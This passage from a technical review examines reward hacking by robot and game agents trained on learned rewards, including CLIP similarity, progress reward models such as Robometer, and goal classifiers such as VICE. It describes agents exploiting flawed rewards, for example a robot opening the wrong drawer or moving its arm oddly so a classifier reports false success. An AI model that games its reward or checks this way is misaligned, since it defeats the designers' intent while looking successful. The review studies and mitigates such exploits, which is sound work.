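If h is conservative enough in every state, the second total cannot be positive, and the first total limits the error. If h is too high somewhere, the second total can grow. The agent is drawn to states with high estimates, so one overestimate can lead it to others. But because this is only an upper limit on the error, it doesn't prove that false positives always slow learning more than false negatives do.

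### BiMI

The researchers' remedy, BiMI, short for binary mutual information, combines a yes-or-no reward with a deduction for rewards that occur too often. Let p(l|τ) be the similarity between instruction l and the agent's recent behaviour τ. Let p(l) be how often the agent's behaviour passed the threshold q for that instruction in the previous round of training. The reward is

r = max(1[p(l|τ) ≥ q] − p(l), 0),

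where the bracket equals 1 if the similarity reaches the threshold and 0 otherwise. The agent receives this reward once and then moves on to the next instruction.

The deduction comes from mutual information, which measures how much one thing tells us about another. Here it is the average of log p(l|τ) − log p(l). The researchers removed the logarithms to make training more stable. If the reward model classifies the agent as climbing a ladder 60% of the time, regardless of what the agent is doing, passing the threshold earns only 0.4. If this happens 2% of the time, passing earns 0.98, so the deduction barely reduces the reward for a rare false positive.

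The researchers wanted at least 90% of known successes to pass the threshold. Their published procedure sets it at the 90th percentile of the scores for known successes, which only about 10% of them would pass. But their CLIP models recognised 95–98% of true matches in tests, so the mistake may be only in the written procedure.

BiMI raised scores by an average of 67% for Pixl2R and 22% for ELLM-. The results for Pixl2R show how much this varied between games:

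| Reward | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra reward | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| CLIP similarity | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.40 |
| Yes-or-no reward | 0.137 | 31.2 | 10.7 |
| BiMI | 0.162 | 37.5 | 7.95 |
| Exploration bonus | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| BiMI and exploration bonus | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |

Most of the average gain came from Minigrid, where the score tripled. About 30% of the pairs that Pixl2R accepted in Minigrid tests were wrong, so BiMI had many false positives to remove. In Crafter, BiMI made the score worse. Agents there need to repeat some actions, such as drinking water, and the deduction penalised them for it. The fixed instructions also left out what to do when zombies attack, which may explain why every CLIP reward in the table did worse in Crafter than no extra reward.

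Across both reward models and all three games, the yes-or-no reward alone raised scores by an average of 36.5%. The paper reports that, excluding Crafter, the deduction added another 23%. This matches the printed scores only if it means 23 percentage points of the original score. The average gain over the yes-or-no reward alone was about 14%.

The exploration bonus alone beat BiMI alone in every game. The clearest case for using BiMI is Montezuma's Revenge, where combining the two did much better than either alone. BiMI also reduced the exploit there, since agents now earned very little reward for falling off cliffs.

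### Misleading scores in robot tasks

*MARVL* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found similar problems with CLIP in simulated tasks such as pressing a button and opening a drawer. Embeddings of pictures from five tasks and three camera positions grouped more by camera than by task. Pictures often matched the wrong instructions about as well as the right one. Even when a robot performed a task correctly, its score went up and down and sometimes fell as it approached the goal.

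They fine-tuned CLIP on 500 pictures to separate the scene from the camera position, and split each task into stages. They also extended goal-baseline regularisation to images by projecting each picture onto the line between a starting picture and a picture of the stage's goal, so the goal is no longer described only in words. Finally, they reduced rewards for scores below a threshold. Unlike BiMI, which sets its threshold from known successes, they set theirs from the scores in the agent's first 10,000 steps, when most of what it does is irrelevant to the task.

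Without the projection or the separate stages, robots still learned the tasks, but more slowly. Without the threshold, they learned to open a door more slowly, and their performance on the button task collapsed during training. These results suggest that cleaner scores help, but they do not show how often robots gamed the original scores. The robots also received a reward for completing the task, which made states that only looked like the goal less attractive. Zhou and colleagues say that BiMI has not effectively solved the problem of false positives, but they did not test it.

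### Separate sentences for safety and danger

*Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) used separate sets of sentences to describe good and bad driving, such as "the car is following the road and lane markings correctly" and "the car is about to crash into another vehicle". The agent earned a small bonus at every step for similarity to the good descriptions, while similarity to the bad ones was meant to increase the penalty for collisions.

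They also multiplied the bonus by a measure of confidence, which was high when either set matched the picture much better than the other. A picture that clearly showed danger could therefore still earn the bonus. In the simulator's hardest setting, the typical multiplier was 0.90–0.98, so it rarely reduced the bonus by much.

Tetteh and Fleming call an episode catastrophic if its collision cost exceeds four times the allowed budget. With CLIP, the share of catastrophic episodes fell from 31.6% to 19.4% in the hardest setting, stayed about the same in the medium one, and rose from 14.0% to 32.7% in the easiest. Some of the improvement in the hardest setting may have occurred because the cars drove less. With CLIP, 28.6% of episodes had no collision cost but also very little driving reward, compared with 5.2% without it.

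The descriptions of danger contributed almost nothing because they barely changed the collision penalty. In a separate racing simulator, their scores were lower on average in the 1 to 40 steps before a collision than at other times, even though one description was of a car about to crash.

Agents in the racing simulator seem to have collected the CLIP bonus simply by staying in the episode, without learning any particular trick to earn it. Agents trained with three different methods earned almost the same bonus, about 0.064 per step, which corresponds to a cosine of about 0.27. Their rewards could easily be mistaken for evidence of gaming, because the bonus made up nearly all of the total for one group, 63.63 of an average 63.88 points, yet no agent completed any of the route's seven stages. That was true across 1,000 test episodes, whether or not the agents had trained with CLIP.

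## A robot that opens the wrong drawer

CLIP learned to match images with captions, which rarely describe how much of a task is done. Roboticists have therefore begun to train progress reward models, which use camera images to score a robot's progress on an instructed task. In *CriticHack*, Luo and colleagues trained a simulated robot with two of these models. The robot became better at opening the drawer named in its instructions, but also more likely to open a different one.

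### How progress reward models work

In *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) sort these models by their inputs and outputs. The input may be a single image, the video so far, or a pair of images from before and after an action. The goal is usually a sentence but can be a picture or a demonstration. The output may be a score for the current state, an estimate of how much the last action helped, or a ranking of two attempts.

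Some progress models still compare embeddings. LIV starts from CLIP and continues training on videos of people working in kitchens, so that the image embeddings should move closer to the instruction's embedding as the task advances. Other models pass the images and the instruction through one network that outputs a score directly, without computing a distance to a goal. This network can in principle learn how particular words relate to particular objects, but whether it does depends on its training examples.

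Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, built a direct scorer from a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters. It receives an instruction and eight video frames, and they trained it on more than a million videos to make three predictions:

- **Progress.** In a successful video of T frames, the target for frame t is t/T, so the middle frame counts as half done.
- **Success.** The model estimates the probability that the robot has completed the task.
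- **Preference.** Given two videos, the model predicts which one better fulfils the instruction. This lets it learn from failed attempts, which have no obvious progress score.

Liang and colleagues created more examples of failure by playing parts of successful videos backwards. They also paired videos with instructions for other tasks and set the target progress for these pairs to 0.

In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained a model to grade a robot's whole attempt from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect). Most of their videos showed successes, so they created less successful examples by cutting videos short and by using language models to write instructions that a video fulfilled only partly or not at all.

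Researchers usually validate such models on stored videos. Liang and colleagues checked whether scores rose over time in videos of successful attempts and whether successes outscored partial successes and failures. Lee and colleagues measured the average error in the grades. In simulation, robots trained with their more accurate models also succeeded more often, with a correlation of 0.83. On a real arm, training with RoboReward's 8-billion-parameter version raised success at opening a drawer from 10% to 80% over 20 trials, compared with 90% when a person gave the rewards.

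Liang and colleagues had already noticed that RoboReward often gave the maximum score to a robot that picked up the wrong object. A robot trained with RoboReward reached a 55% success rate on a real task, compared with 85% for one trained with Robometer. Luo and colleagues found that Robometer makes the same kind of mistake.

### The drawer experiment

The simulated cabinet has three drawers, and the upper one starts partly open. The robot must open the middle drawer by at least 54 millimetres. If it fails and pulls the upper drawer more than 20 millimetres further out, Luo and colleagues count the attempt as a wrong-object failure. They take these measurements from the simulator's internal records, which the reward model does not receive.

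The robot used a diffusion policy, which starts with random numbers and refines them step by step into a short series of movements. After learning from demonstrations, it opened the middle drawer in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. The researchers then trained it for 5,040 more attempts, using Robometer's final estimate of the probability of success as the reward. For comparison, they trained other copies on the simulator's measure of how far the middle drawer had opened. They tested every trained policy on the same 512 episodes.

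| Reward used in training | Training runs | Change in success | Change in wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 points | +10.9 points |
| RoboReward-8B | 3 | +5.9 points | +11.6 points |
| Simulator's completion signal | 5 | +13.9 points | +1.6 points |

The 1.6-point increase is small enough to be chance. Both failures and successes increased in every run with Robometer or RoboReward. Only the reward differed between the groups, so it must have caused the extra wrong-drawer failures.

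Over eight runs with each reward, policies trained on Robometer earned higher Robometer scores than policies trained on the simulator's signal, but their success rate was 4.5 points lower. This fits Skalse and colleagues' definition of reward hacking. Tracking only the Robometer score and success rate of the Robometer policies would not have revealed the hack, because both rose during training.

Luo and colleagues then ran the policies on a real robot arm with a matching cabinet, without further training. They tested three trained policies for each reward, 40 times each, and the initial policy 120 times.

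| Policy | Trials | Successes | Wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 120 | 13 | 10 |
| Trained with Robometer | 120 | 21 | 29 |
| Trained with the completion signal | 120 | 24 | 12 |

The robot opened the wrong drawer more often with Robometer than with the completion signal, by 14.2 percentage points (95% interval roughly 4 to 25). It also succeeded more often with Robometer, but that increase was small enough to be due to chance.

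### Why both outcomes grow

In the earlier look-alike example, the agent gave up on the real goal because a substitute was easier to reach. Here, the robot got better at the real goal too. Luo and colleagues explain this with a standard result about training that rewards a policy but penalises it for moving away from its starting behaviour. Let π₀ be the initial policy, τ one complete attempt, r(τ) its reward and β the strength of the penalty. The best policy is then

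π(τ) ∝ π₀(τ) · exp(r(τ)/β).

Training multiplies the probability of each attempt by a factor that grows with its reward, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. An outcome can therefore become more common without having the highest score. When training pressure is weak (β is large), it only needs to score above the average of the attempts it can replace.

On the drawer task, a wrong-drawer failure can replace any other attempt. Robometer gave the initial policy's successes an average score of 0.64, its wrong-drawer failures 0.61 and all its attempts 0.32, so the remaining failures, in which the robot mostly achieved little, averaged about 0.18. The table applies the formula to these numbers, assuming for simplicity that every attempt gets the average score for its outcome.

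| Training pressure (1/β) | Success | Wrong drawer | Other failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (initial policy) | 17% | 14% | 69% |
| 2 | 29% | 23% | 48% |
| 10 | 61% | 37% | 2% |
| 100 | 96% | 4% | 0% |

At first, successes and wrong-drawer failures both replace the low-scoring failures. The small gap between the scores of successes (0.64) and wrong-drawer failures (0.61) starts to matter only when the low-scoring failures have almost disappeared, and successes replace the wrong-drawer failures only under very strong pressure.

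The researchers saw this pattern when they compared the same test episodes before and after training, using a second drawer layout and a policy that already had some training with learned rewards. Across five runs, among attempts that had first failed in ways other than opening the wrong drawer, 302 became successes and 189 became wrong-drawer failures. Only 45 successes became wrong-drawer failures.

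With this second policy, wrong-drawer failures scored higher than successes on average, 0.70 against 0.63, so strong pressure to raise the score should make success fall. In a separate experiment, the researchers kept the policy fixed and trained only a choice among 24 sets of starting noise. In one run, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54 out of 64, while successes fell from 12 to 4.

### What an accuracy score hides

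Robometer still looked accurate by the usual standard. If we pick one success and one failure at random from the initial policy's attempts, the success has the higher score about 85% of the time. But 352 of the 424 failures were attempts in which the robot opened neither drawer far enough to count. Successes outscored these 91.4% of the time and outscored the 72 wrong-drawer failures only 53.9% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. The overall figure is the weighted average:

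(72/424) × 0.539 + (352/424) × 0.914 ≈ 0.850.

Luo and colleagues also rescored stored attempts with different instructions. With "pick up the cup", scores fell to around 0.01, so Robometer's scores do distinguish between kinds of task. But they depended very little on which drawer the instruction named. With "open the top drawer", attempts that opened the middle drawer averaged 0.747, while attempts that opened the top drawer averaged 0.602.

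These results are consistent with the correlation Lee and colleagues found between accuracy and success, since the robots in the drawer experiment did succeed more often. But neither measure shows whether a particular kind of failure is also becoming more common.

### A test before training

A designer can apply the rule about competing outcomes before training, because it uses only the initial policy's attempts. They run the policy, label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure, and score them all with the reward model. If the wrong-object failures score above the attempts they compete with, training will probably produce more of them. The test took 120 to 512 attempts in the experiments, few enough for a person to label from video. On the real robot's videos, the initial policy's wrong-drawer failures scored 0.59 on average, compared with 0.10 for all attempts,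 so a designer using this test would have seen the warning sign there too.

The designer also needs to work out which attempts compete with each other. Luo and colleagues show why with a stacking task in which the robot must put a bright red cube on a wooden block and leave a second cube alone. The initial policy mostly chose a cube by its position, so it stacked the wrong cube in place of the right one. The scores to compare were therefore those of these two outcomes.

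Robometer tended to give higher scores to stacks made with the cube from the second position. When that cube was the wrong one, but nearly the same red as the correct one, wrong stacks averaged 0.67 and correct ones 0.55. The researchers predicted that wrong stacks would become more common, and training raised their share from 20% to 69%. After the researchers swapped the cubes, correct stacks averaged 0.73 and wrong ones 0.52. They predicted no increase in wrong stacks, whose share fell from 18% to zero. Comparing the wrong stacks' score with the average for all attempts, as on the drawer task, would have wrongly predicted an increase after the swap, because that average was only 0.34.

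The test was right in all nine studies that fine-tuned the full policy, and in seven of them the researchers made the prediction before training. It also did better than the usual kind of accuracy score. Across the drawer runs that trained only the choice of starting noise, the later change in wrong-drawer failures correlated at 0.80 with the gap between the wrong-drawer score and the average, but at only 0.10 with how reliably successes outscored wrong-drawer failures.

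The formula is less reliable about the size of a change. For one alternative reward, it implied a 33-point rise in success, but the actual rise was 16 points. The test also cannot score behaviour that the initial policy never showed, and full fine-tuning can create such behaviour. The designer still has to know which mistakes to look for.

### Putting the other objects back

If a reward fails the test, gentler training only slows the problem down. Wrong-drawer failures were already increasing at the first checkpoint and kept increasing. Luo and colleagues also tried subtracting the score for "open the top drawer" from the score for the correct instruction, but wrong-drawer failures scored higher than successes on this measure.

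The repair that worked changes the images that Robometer receives. After each attempt, the simulator returns every object not named in the instruction to its starting position, renders the frames again and sends them to Robometer. An attempt that opened only the upper drawer then looks like one that opened nothing. The average score for wrong-drawer failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27. The average for successes fell only from 0.64 to 0.61.

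Training with this reward raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.9, about the same as with the simulator's completion signal. Wrong stacks disappeared in the layout where they had reached 69%, and success there rose from 19% to 82%. On the real robot, the new policies made 13 wrong-drawer failures in 120 trials, compared with 29 for the Robometer policies. Rendering the frames again without moving anything back did not help, so the reset fixed the problem.

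The repair needs a simulator during training, although the finished policy can run on a real robot. It also hides whether the other objects moved, so the reward cannot discourage a robot from knocking them about on the way to a success. Luo and colleagues tried giving no reward if any unnamed object moved more than a millimetre. But the initial policy had nudged another drawer at least that far in 85 of its 88 successes, and training with this rule cut successes from 88 to 25 out of 512.

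### Raising the threshold for success

*VLAW* counts an attempt as a success only if its reward model gives a probability of success above 0.8, because the model's plain yes-or-no answers accepted too many failures. On 40 labelled attempts, those answers accepted 15 of 22 successes and 8 of 18 failures, so more than a third of the accepted attempts were failures. The model chose which simulated attempts the robot should imitate, so each failure it accepted became a training example. The labels do not separate wrong-object failures from other kinds, so it is unclear how well the threshold removed wrong-object failures.

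A threshold on Robometer's output can accept a larger share of wrong-drawer failures than of successes. The Robometer developers' training method ends an attempt once the probability of success passes 0.6. In the experiments that trained only the choice of starting noise, 89% of wrong-drawer failures passed that threshold, compared with 73% of successes and 2% of other failures.

A stricter threshold could make this worse. Luo and colleagues ranked 20,992 attempts from the second drawer layout by score. Wrong-drawer failures made up 36% of all attempts that either succeeded or failed in this way, 61% of the 256 highest-scoring attempts, and 13 of the top 16.

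*VLM-AR3L* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter threshold for a model that compares an earlier image with a later one. The agent earns a reward only if the model confidently favours the later image whichever is shown first. This removes judgments that depend on the order, but it would not help with a model that consistently treats opening the upper drawer as progress.

### Comparing failures with the robot's own successes

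Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SRPO*, use similarity only to grade failures. The simulator decides which attempts succeeded, and these all receive a reward of 1. A pretrained video model called V-JEPA 2 then turns each attempt into an embedding. The method groups the embeddings of the successes into clusters and measures the squared distance d from each failure to the nearest cluster centre. A failure earns

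g = φ((d − d̄)/σ),

where d̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the distances for all the failures. The function φ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1, with higher rewards for shorter distances.

A failure therefore can't earn as much as a success, which removes the worst kind of error. But training reinforces any attempt whose reward is above its group's average, so the rule about competing outcomes still applies. Suppose the robot starts with the mix of outcomes from the drawer experiment, and wrong-drawer failures earn 0.8 because they look much like successes, while other failures earn 0.3. The average is 0.17 × 1 + 0.14 × 0.8 + 0.69 × 0.3 ≈ 0.49, so training would at first encourage the robot to open the wrong drawer. It would discourage wrong-drawer attempts once successes became common enough to push the average above 0.8.

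The method raised the average success rate on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks, from 48.9% to 99.2%, so fewer than 1% of attempts failed for any reason. A version that used a general-purpose image embedding levelled off at around 85%, so the choice of embedding matters. On a harder version of the tasks, with changes to the camera, lighting and other conditions, success reached only 59.6%, and the results do not show how many of the failures involved the wrong object.

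The method also needs a reliable record of which attempts succeeded, and designers often turn to Robometer because they lack one. If a success detector wrongly labeled wrong-drawer attempts as successes, those failures could enter the reference set, and later attempts would earn more reward for resembling them.

### Better training data

Training on examples of failure makes reward models more accurate. When Lee and colleagues trained their smaller model with the rewritten instructions and shortened videos, its average error on the five-point scale was 0.845, compared with 1.450 without them. But on the drawer task, the larger model, trained with the same kinds of examples, gave successes and wrong-drawer failures the same average score of 0.95 out of 1.

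The likely reason is that many of the artificial failures are too easy to recognise. A model can learn that a video of towel folding does not show a drawer opening and still be unable to tell one drawer from another. Luo and colleagues recommend adding videos in which the robot performs the right action on another object in the same scene. They haven't retrained Robometer this way, but they trained a small classifier on 384 labelled drawer attempts, including attempts by policies that had exploited learned rewards. When it replaced Robometer as the reward for the policy in the second layout, success rose by 15.8 points and wrong-drawer failures did not increase. But the classifier works only for that task, and its labels came from the simulator.

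A more elaborate training objective may add less than it seems to. Roy, Barbeau and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Learning Objectives of Vision-Language Reward Models*, compared several objectives using the same pretrained model and the same 132 demonstrations. The simplest was a triplet loss. Let v be the embedding of the instruction, x₁ an earlier image from a successful attempt, x₂ a later one and S the similarity between two embeddings. The loss is

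max(0, S(v, x₁) − S(v, x₂) + α).

Training lowers this loss until the later image's similarity to the instruction exceeds the earlier image's by at least the margin α. If the similarity is 0.45 for the earlier image and 0.50 for the later one, and the margin is 0.10, the loss is 0.05, so training keeps widening the gap between the two similarities.

Roy and colleagues tested the models on three tasks they had left out of training: pressing a button, opening a drawer and opening a door. Each model had to pick which of two moments had the higher true reward. Models trained with the triplet loss were right 68.9% of the time on average, compared with 66.4% for the objective behind R3M, an earlier model, and 52.1% for LIV's. Guessing would give 50%. Roy and colleagues suggest that much of the apparent progress in recent methods comes from differences in data and model design.

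The triplet loss did only slightly better than R3M's objective, and LIV's was unstable in training and needed a different learning rate. None of the objectives tracked a robot's progress well as it opened a door. Roy and colleagues didn't train a robot with any of these models, so the comparison doesn't show which would be hardest to exploit. The triplet loss also uses only the order of images within successful attempts, so it doesn't directly teach a model to give a lower score to a robot that opens the wrong drawer.

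A training objective can still matter when it lets a model learn from new kinds of comparison. When Liang and colleagues added comparisons between videos to Robometer's training, the agreement between its rankings of successful, partly successful and failed attempts and the true order rose from 0.31 to 0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement. Adding real failures raised it to 0.64. This test also combines all kinds of failure in one number.

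## Goal classifiers trained on photographs of success

In the drawer experiment, a small classifier trained only on that task gave a safer reward than Robometer. Such goal classifiers learn to tell images of success from images of failure, and roboticists used them long before progress reward models. An agent can exploit a goal classifier by producing images unlike any in its training set.

### Why unfamiliar images can score highly

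A goal classifier estimates the probability that an image shows the finished task. Luo, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *SERL*, a software package for training real robots, turn this estimate into a reward:

r(s) = log p(success | image of s)

The reward is −0.01 when the estimate is 0.99, −0.69 when it is 0.5 and −4.61 when it is 0.01.

A single classifier can accept several versions of success, while a target photograph shows only one. *End-to-end deep reinforcement learning without reward engineering* (Singh, 2019) describes a robot that had to put a book into any open slot on a shelf and usually chose the nearest.

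The classifier learns what to output only for images like its training examples, and it may be confidently wrong on others. Suppose it mistakes one unfamiliar image in 10,000 for a success. A test on 500 such images would probably miss the problem. A robot that records ten images a second produces 36,000 in an hour, so it could come across three or four of these mistakes. Reinforcement learning then makes the actions that led to them more likely. It does this for any mistaken success, whether or not the image is familiar, but most of the classifier's remaining errors are on unfamiliar images because it already gives familiar failures low scores.

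Suppose a robot must push an object onto a red marker. The object hides the marker in every photograph of success, and the marker is visible in every photograph of failure. A classifier could separate the two sets perfectly by checking whether the marker is visible. The robot could then earn full reward by covering the marker with its arm.

Singh shows a recording of a robot gaming a similar task. The robot had to push a green object onto a red marker. Instead, it moved its arm "in a peculiar way" that the examples of failure did not include, and the classifier gave a success probability of 1.0 although the object was not on the marker. This is direct evidence of gaming, because the recording shows both the high reward and the failed task, but it is a single example. Singh concludes that preventing this would require examples of failure that cover everything the robot might do, which is rarely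 practical.

### Adding the agent's own states as failures

Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, proposed letting the agent supply the failures. Their method, VICE, needs only examples of success from the designer. The agent acts for a while, and the classifier learns to tell the designer's examples from the states the agent has just visited. The agent then trains on the updated classifier, and the cycle repeats. The classifier is therefore a discriminator, with the form

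D(s, a) = exp f(s, a) / (exp f(s, a) + π(a|s)).

Here f(s, a) is the network's learned score for taking action a in state s, and π(a|s) is the probability that the policy chooses that action. VICE uses the reward log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to

f(s, a) − log π(a|s).

The first term estimates the log-probability of success, up to a constant, and the second encourages the agent to keep varying its actions. Because the formula already includes the policy's probability for each action, f does not have to account for it. Fu and colleagues note that this is only approximate, since the formula ignores how the policy changes which states the agent visits.

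A simpler discriminator, which receives only the state, shows what happens to an exploit. If a state makes up a share p₊ of the success examples and a share p₋ of the agent's states, and training gives both sets equal weight, the best possible output is

D(s) = p₊ / (p₊ + p₋).

| State | Share of success examples | Share of agent's states | Best output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit, before the agent finds it | 0% | 0% | Not determined |
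| Exploit, once the agent uses it | 0% | 30% | 0 |
| Real success, early in training | 20% | 1% | 0.95 |
| Real success, late in training | 20% | 20% | 0.50 |
| Real success missing from the examples | 0% | 20% | 0 |

Until the agent finds an exploit, nothing in the classifier's training data determines the exploit's score. Once the agent uses the exploit often, the classifier learns to score it near 0 and the reward disappears. The agent then has to try something else, perhaps another exploit, which the next update can remove in turn. If the classifier trains only on the latest attempts, it may stop giving an old exploit a low score after the agent abandons it. Luo and colleagues' *SERL* describes a version of VICE that avoids this by keeping all the states the agent has visited.

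VICE also labels the agent's real successes as failures. This does limited harm if the designer's examples include similar states, because the opposing labels bring the score to 0.50, still well above that of an exploit. But if a real success is missing from the examples, such as a book in a slot that nobody photographed, the classifier scores it as low as an exploit.

The problem grows as the agent improves. *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020), which studies the same problem in agents that copy whole demonstrations, explains that when the agent is nearly perfect, the discriminator has to rely on accidental details of the examples. Real successes may then score as low as failures. *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward* (2018) tries to avoid this by leaving the agent's highest-scoring states out of the negative examples, since they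 may be successes. But exploits also score highly, so this rule can leave them out too, and the classifier then doesn't learn to reject them.

Removing exploits may be worth having some successes mislabelled as failures. *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State* (2019) found in a simple experiment that false positives hurt learning more than false negatives, and *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* later found the same in games.

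*MURAL* (2021) also uses the agent's states as negatives, but makes the classifier less certain about unfamiliar ones. It scores a state by comparing how well a model could fit the data with that state labelled a success and with it labelled a failure. In the simplest case, where the model treats every state separately, a state that the agent has visited N times without success scores 1/(N + 2). A new state therefore scores 0.5, which falls to 0.01 after 98 visits. This rewards the agent for exploring, but the reward shrinks if it keeps returning to the same state.

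### What the VICE experiments measured

Fu and colleagues compared VICE with a fixed classifier, whose examples of failure came from an agent acting at random. They also trained agents on the simulator's true success signal. In the three tasks, a dot had to cross a maze, a four-legged robot called Ant had to crawl to a point 3 metres away, and a robot arm had to push a cylinder to a target. The table gives the average final distance from the goal over five runs.

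| Task | Fixed classifier | VICE | True success signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Ant | 2.71 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Pushing | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

VICE beat the fixed classifier on all three tasks, but these results don't show that agents exploited the fixed classifier. Fu and colleagues warn in their introduction that an agent can do so, but they report only distances, not the classifier's scores for the agents' final states. The Ant agent might have reached a state that the classifier wrongly labeled a success, or it might have received too little guidance to learn to crawl.

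The true success signal gave a reward only inside the goal region, so there were no false positives to exploit, but Ant still ended an average of 1.61 metres from the goal. VICE did better on Ant, and Fu and colleagues explain that its scores guide the agent gradually towards the goal. This guidance could also account for much of VICE's lead over the fixed classifier.

The results above come from a version of VICE that rewards success at every step. Another version rewards the agent for succeeding at least once. If pₜ is the estimated probability of success at step t, the probability of at least one success is

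1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_T).

This removes the incentive to collect the same reward forever, but the formula treats each step as an independent chance of success. If a look-alike scores 0.3 and the agent holds it for ten steps, the estimate rises to 1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.97, even though the scene hasn't changed. Fu and colleagues did not report agents doing this, and their two versions of VICE performed about equally well.

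### Asking a person about the likeliest successes

VICE needs many examples. Fu and colleagues used 500 success states for Ant, 1,000 for the maze and 10,000 for pushing. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Singh et al., 2019) reduced this to about 80 images by adding human labels during training. The system periodically selects an image the robot has recorded, and a person labels whether it shows success.

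The system picks the image that the classifier rates most likely to be a success. A more common approach in machine learning is to ask about the image on which the classifier is least certain, because its label should provide the most information. One measure of uncertainty is entropy, which for a yes-or-no question is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

The entropy of the classifier's prediction is 1 bit when p, the predicted probability of success, is 0.5, and only 0.08 bits when p is 0.99. A system that requests labels for the most uncertain states will therefore choose almost any other state before an exploit that scores 0.99. Yet that exploit is the mistake that most needs correcting, because training makes the robot reach it more often.

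Asking a person whether the highest-scoring image shows success either exposes a false positive that the policy could exploit or supplies another example of success, which may be rare early in training. The label still depends on what the person can judge from the image, as OpenAI's grasping robot showed.

Singh and colleagues tested the method on a real robot arm that had to push a mug onto a coaster, drape a cloth over a box and put a book on a shelf. The person answered 25 queries for pushing and up to 75 for the other tasks, while the robot practiced for one to four hours. Each success rate below comes from ten trials.

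| Reward | Pushing | Draping | Shelving |
|---|---|---|---|
| VICE with queries | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Queries without VICE | 60% | 100% | 0% |
| VICE without queries | 0% | 100% | 60% |
| Fixed classifier | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Only the combination of VICE and queries worked on every task. Queries alone leave most of the robot's failures out of the training set, because a person labels so few images. VICE alone includes those failures but has only the original 80 examples of success. These differences may explain why each method failed on a different task.

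Each result comes from only ten trials, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. Even ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 69%. The contrasts between 0% and 100% are much stronger evidence about the trained policies, but they are little help in estimating how much results would vary if the researchers repeated the training.

The fixed classifier's 0% success rate alone does not prove gaming, because the robot may have failed to learn how to earn the reward. Singh's recording of the green object shows that robots can exploit these classifiers, but not how many of the 30 failed trials involved an exploit.

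### Rewarding the hand instead of the cloth

Singh and colleagues also tried a much simpler reward for the cloth-draping task. They rewarded the robot for reducing the straight-line distance between its hand and the hand's position at the end of a successful attempt. The robot moved its hand straight to that position and left the cloth undraped.

Here the designers knew exactly what they were rewarding. The reward was high because the hand reached its target, but the cloth shows that the task failed. The behaviour therefore fits the definition of reward hacking, even though the robot found no surprising trick.

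The robot can't drape the cloth by moving in a straight line, so it has to take a longer path. Suppose the reward at each step is the negative distance to the goal in centimetres. A direct path with distances of 30, 20, 10 and 0 earns −60 in total. A path that first lifts the cloth over the box might have distances of 30, 32, 20, 10 and 0, which total −92, so the robot would earn less reward for doing the task properly.

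The robot in this test also received only its hand's position as input, not the camera images the successful robots received, so it could not react to how the cloth was hanging. Images might have helped it control the cloth, but they would not have changed which path earned the most reward.

### Fixed classifiers with human corrections

Several later systems returned to fixed classifiers and changed the role people played. *SERL* includes VICE as an option, but Luo and colleagues used fixed classifiers for the two tasks with image-based rewards, which were routing a cable and moving an object between bins. They started each robot with 20 demonstrations, and the trained robots succeeded in all 100 trials of each task.

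*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a recipe that others have since adopted. An operator steers the robot by hand to collect about 200 images of success and 1,000 of failure for the classifier in around five minutes. If the classifier makes mistakes, the operator collects more examples to correct them. During training, instead of answering questions about images, the operator watches the robot and takes control when it gets stuck or does something undesirable.

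The classifiers were usually more than 95% accurate on test images, and the trained robots reached 100% success on every task, including fitting computer parts and assembling a shelf. In one demonstration, the computer started up after the robot assembled parts of its motherboard. This was a useful check on the classifier, because a part that only looked properly connected might have stopped the computer from working.

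These results are much better than the fixed classifier's 0% in 2019, but the newer systems differ in too many ways to tell what prevented exploitation. Demonstrations probably help by starting the robot near real successes, so it is less likely to search for strange alternatives. Human corrections may keep it there, although the robots in *SERL* succeeded without them.

Without such help, a classifier with 95% accuracy would not be reassuring. *HACTS* (2025), which used the same recipe to teach a robot to close a rubbish bin, checks the classifier at every step. If a classifier wrongly accepts 5% of failure images and its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false success over 100 steps is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or more than 99%. Requiring two positive results in a row lowers this to about 21%. Real mistakes are not independent, though, because neighbouring images look alike, and a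 robot that has found an exploit can hold the same position for two steps.

### Classifiers that keep learning

Fixed classifiers can also fail when the scene changes. *EvoHIL* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) updates its classifier during training in a way that resembles VICE. Only images that the operator confirms as successes become positive examples. All others become provisional negatives, even if the classifier accepted them, so an exploit becomes an example of failure unless the operator confirms it.

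The robot receives a reward when the operator confirms success or when the classifier's estimate exceeds 0.95 for two images in a row. To prevent sudden changes, the system accepts an update only if the new classifier exceeds 92% balanced accuracy on images set aside for testing. Balanced accuracy is the average of accuracy on positives and accuracy on negatives, so guessing gives 50%. The system then moves the classifier's parameters only a tenth of the way towards the new version.

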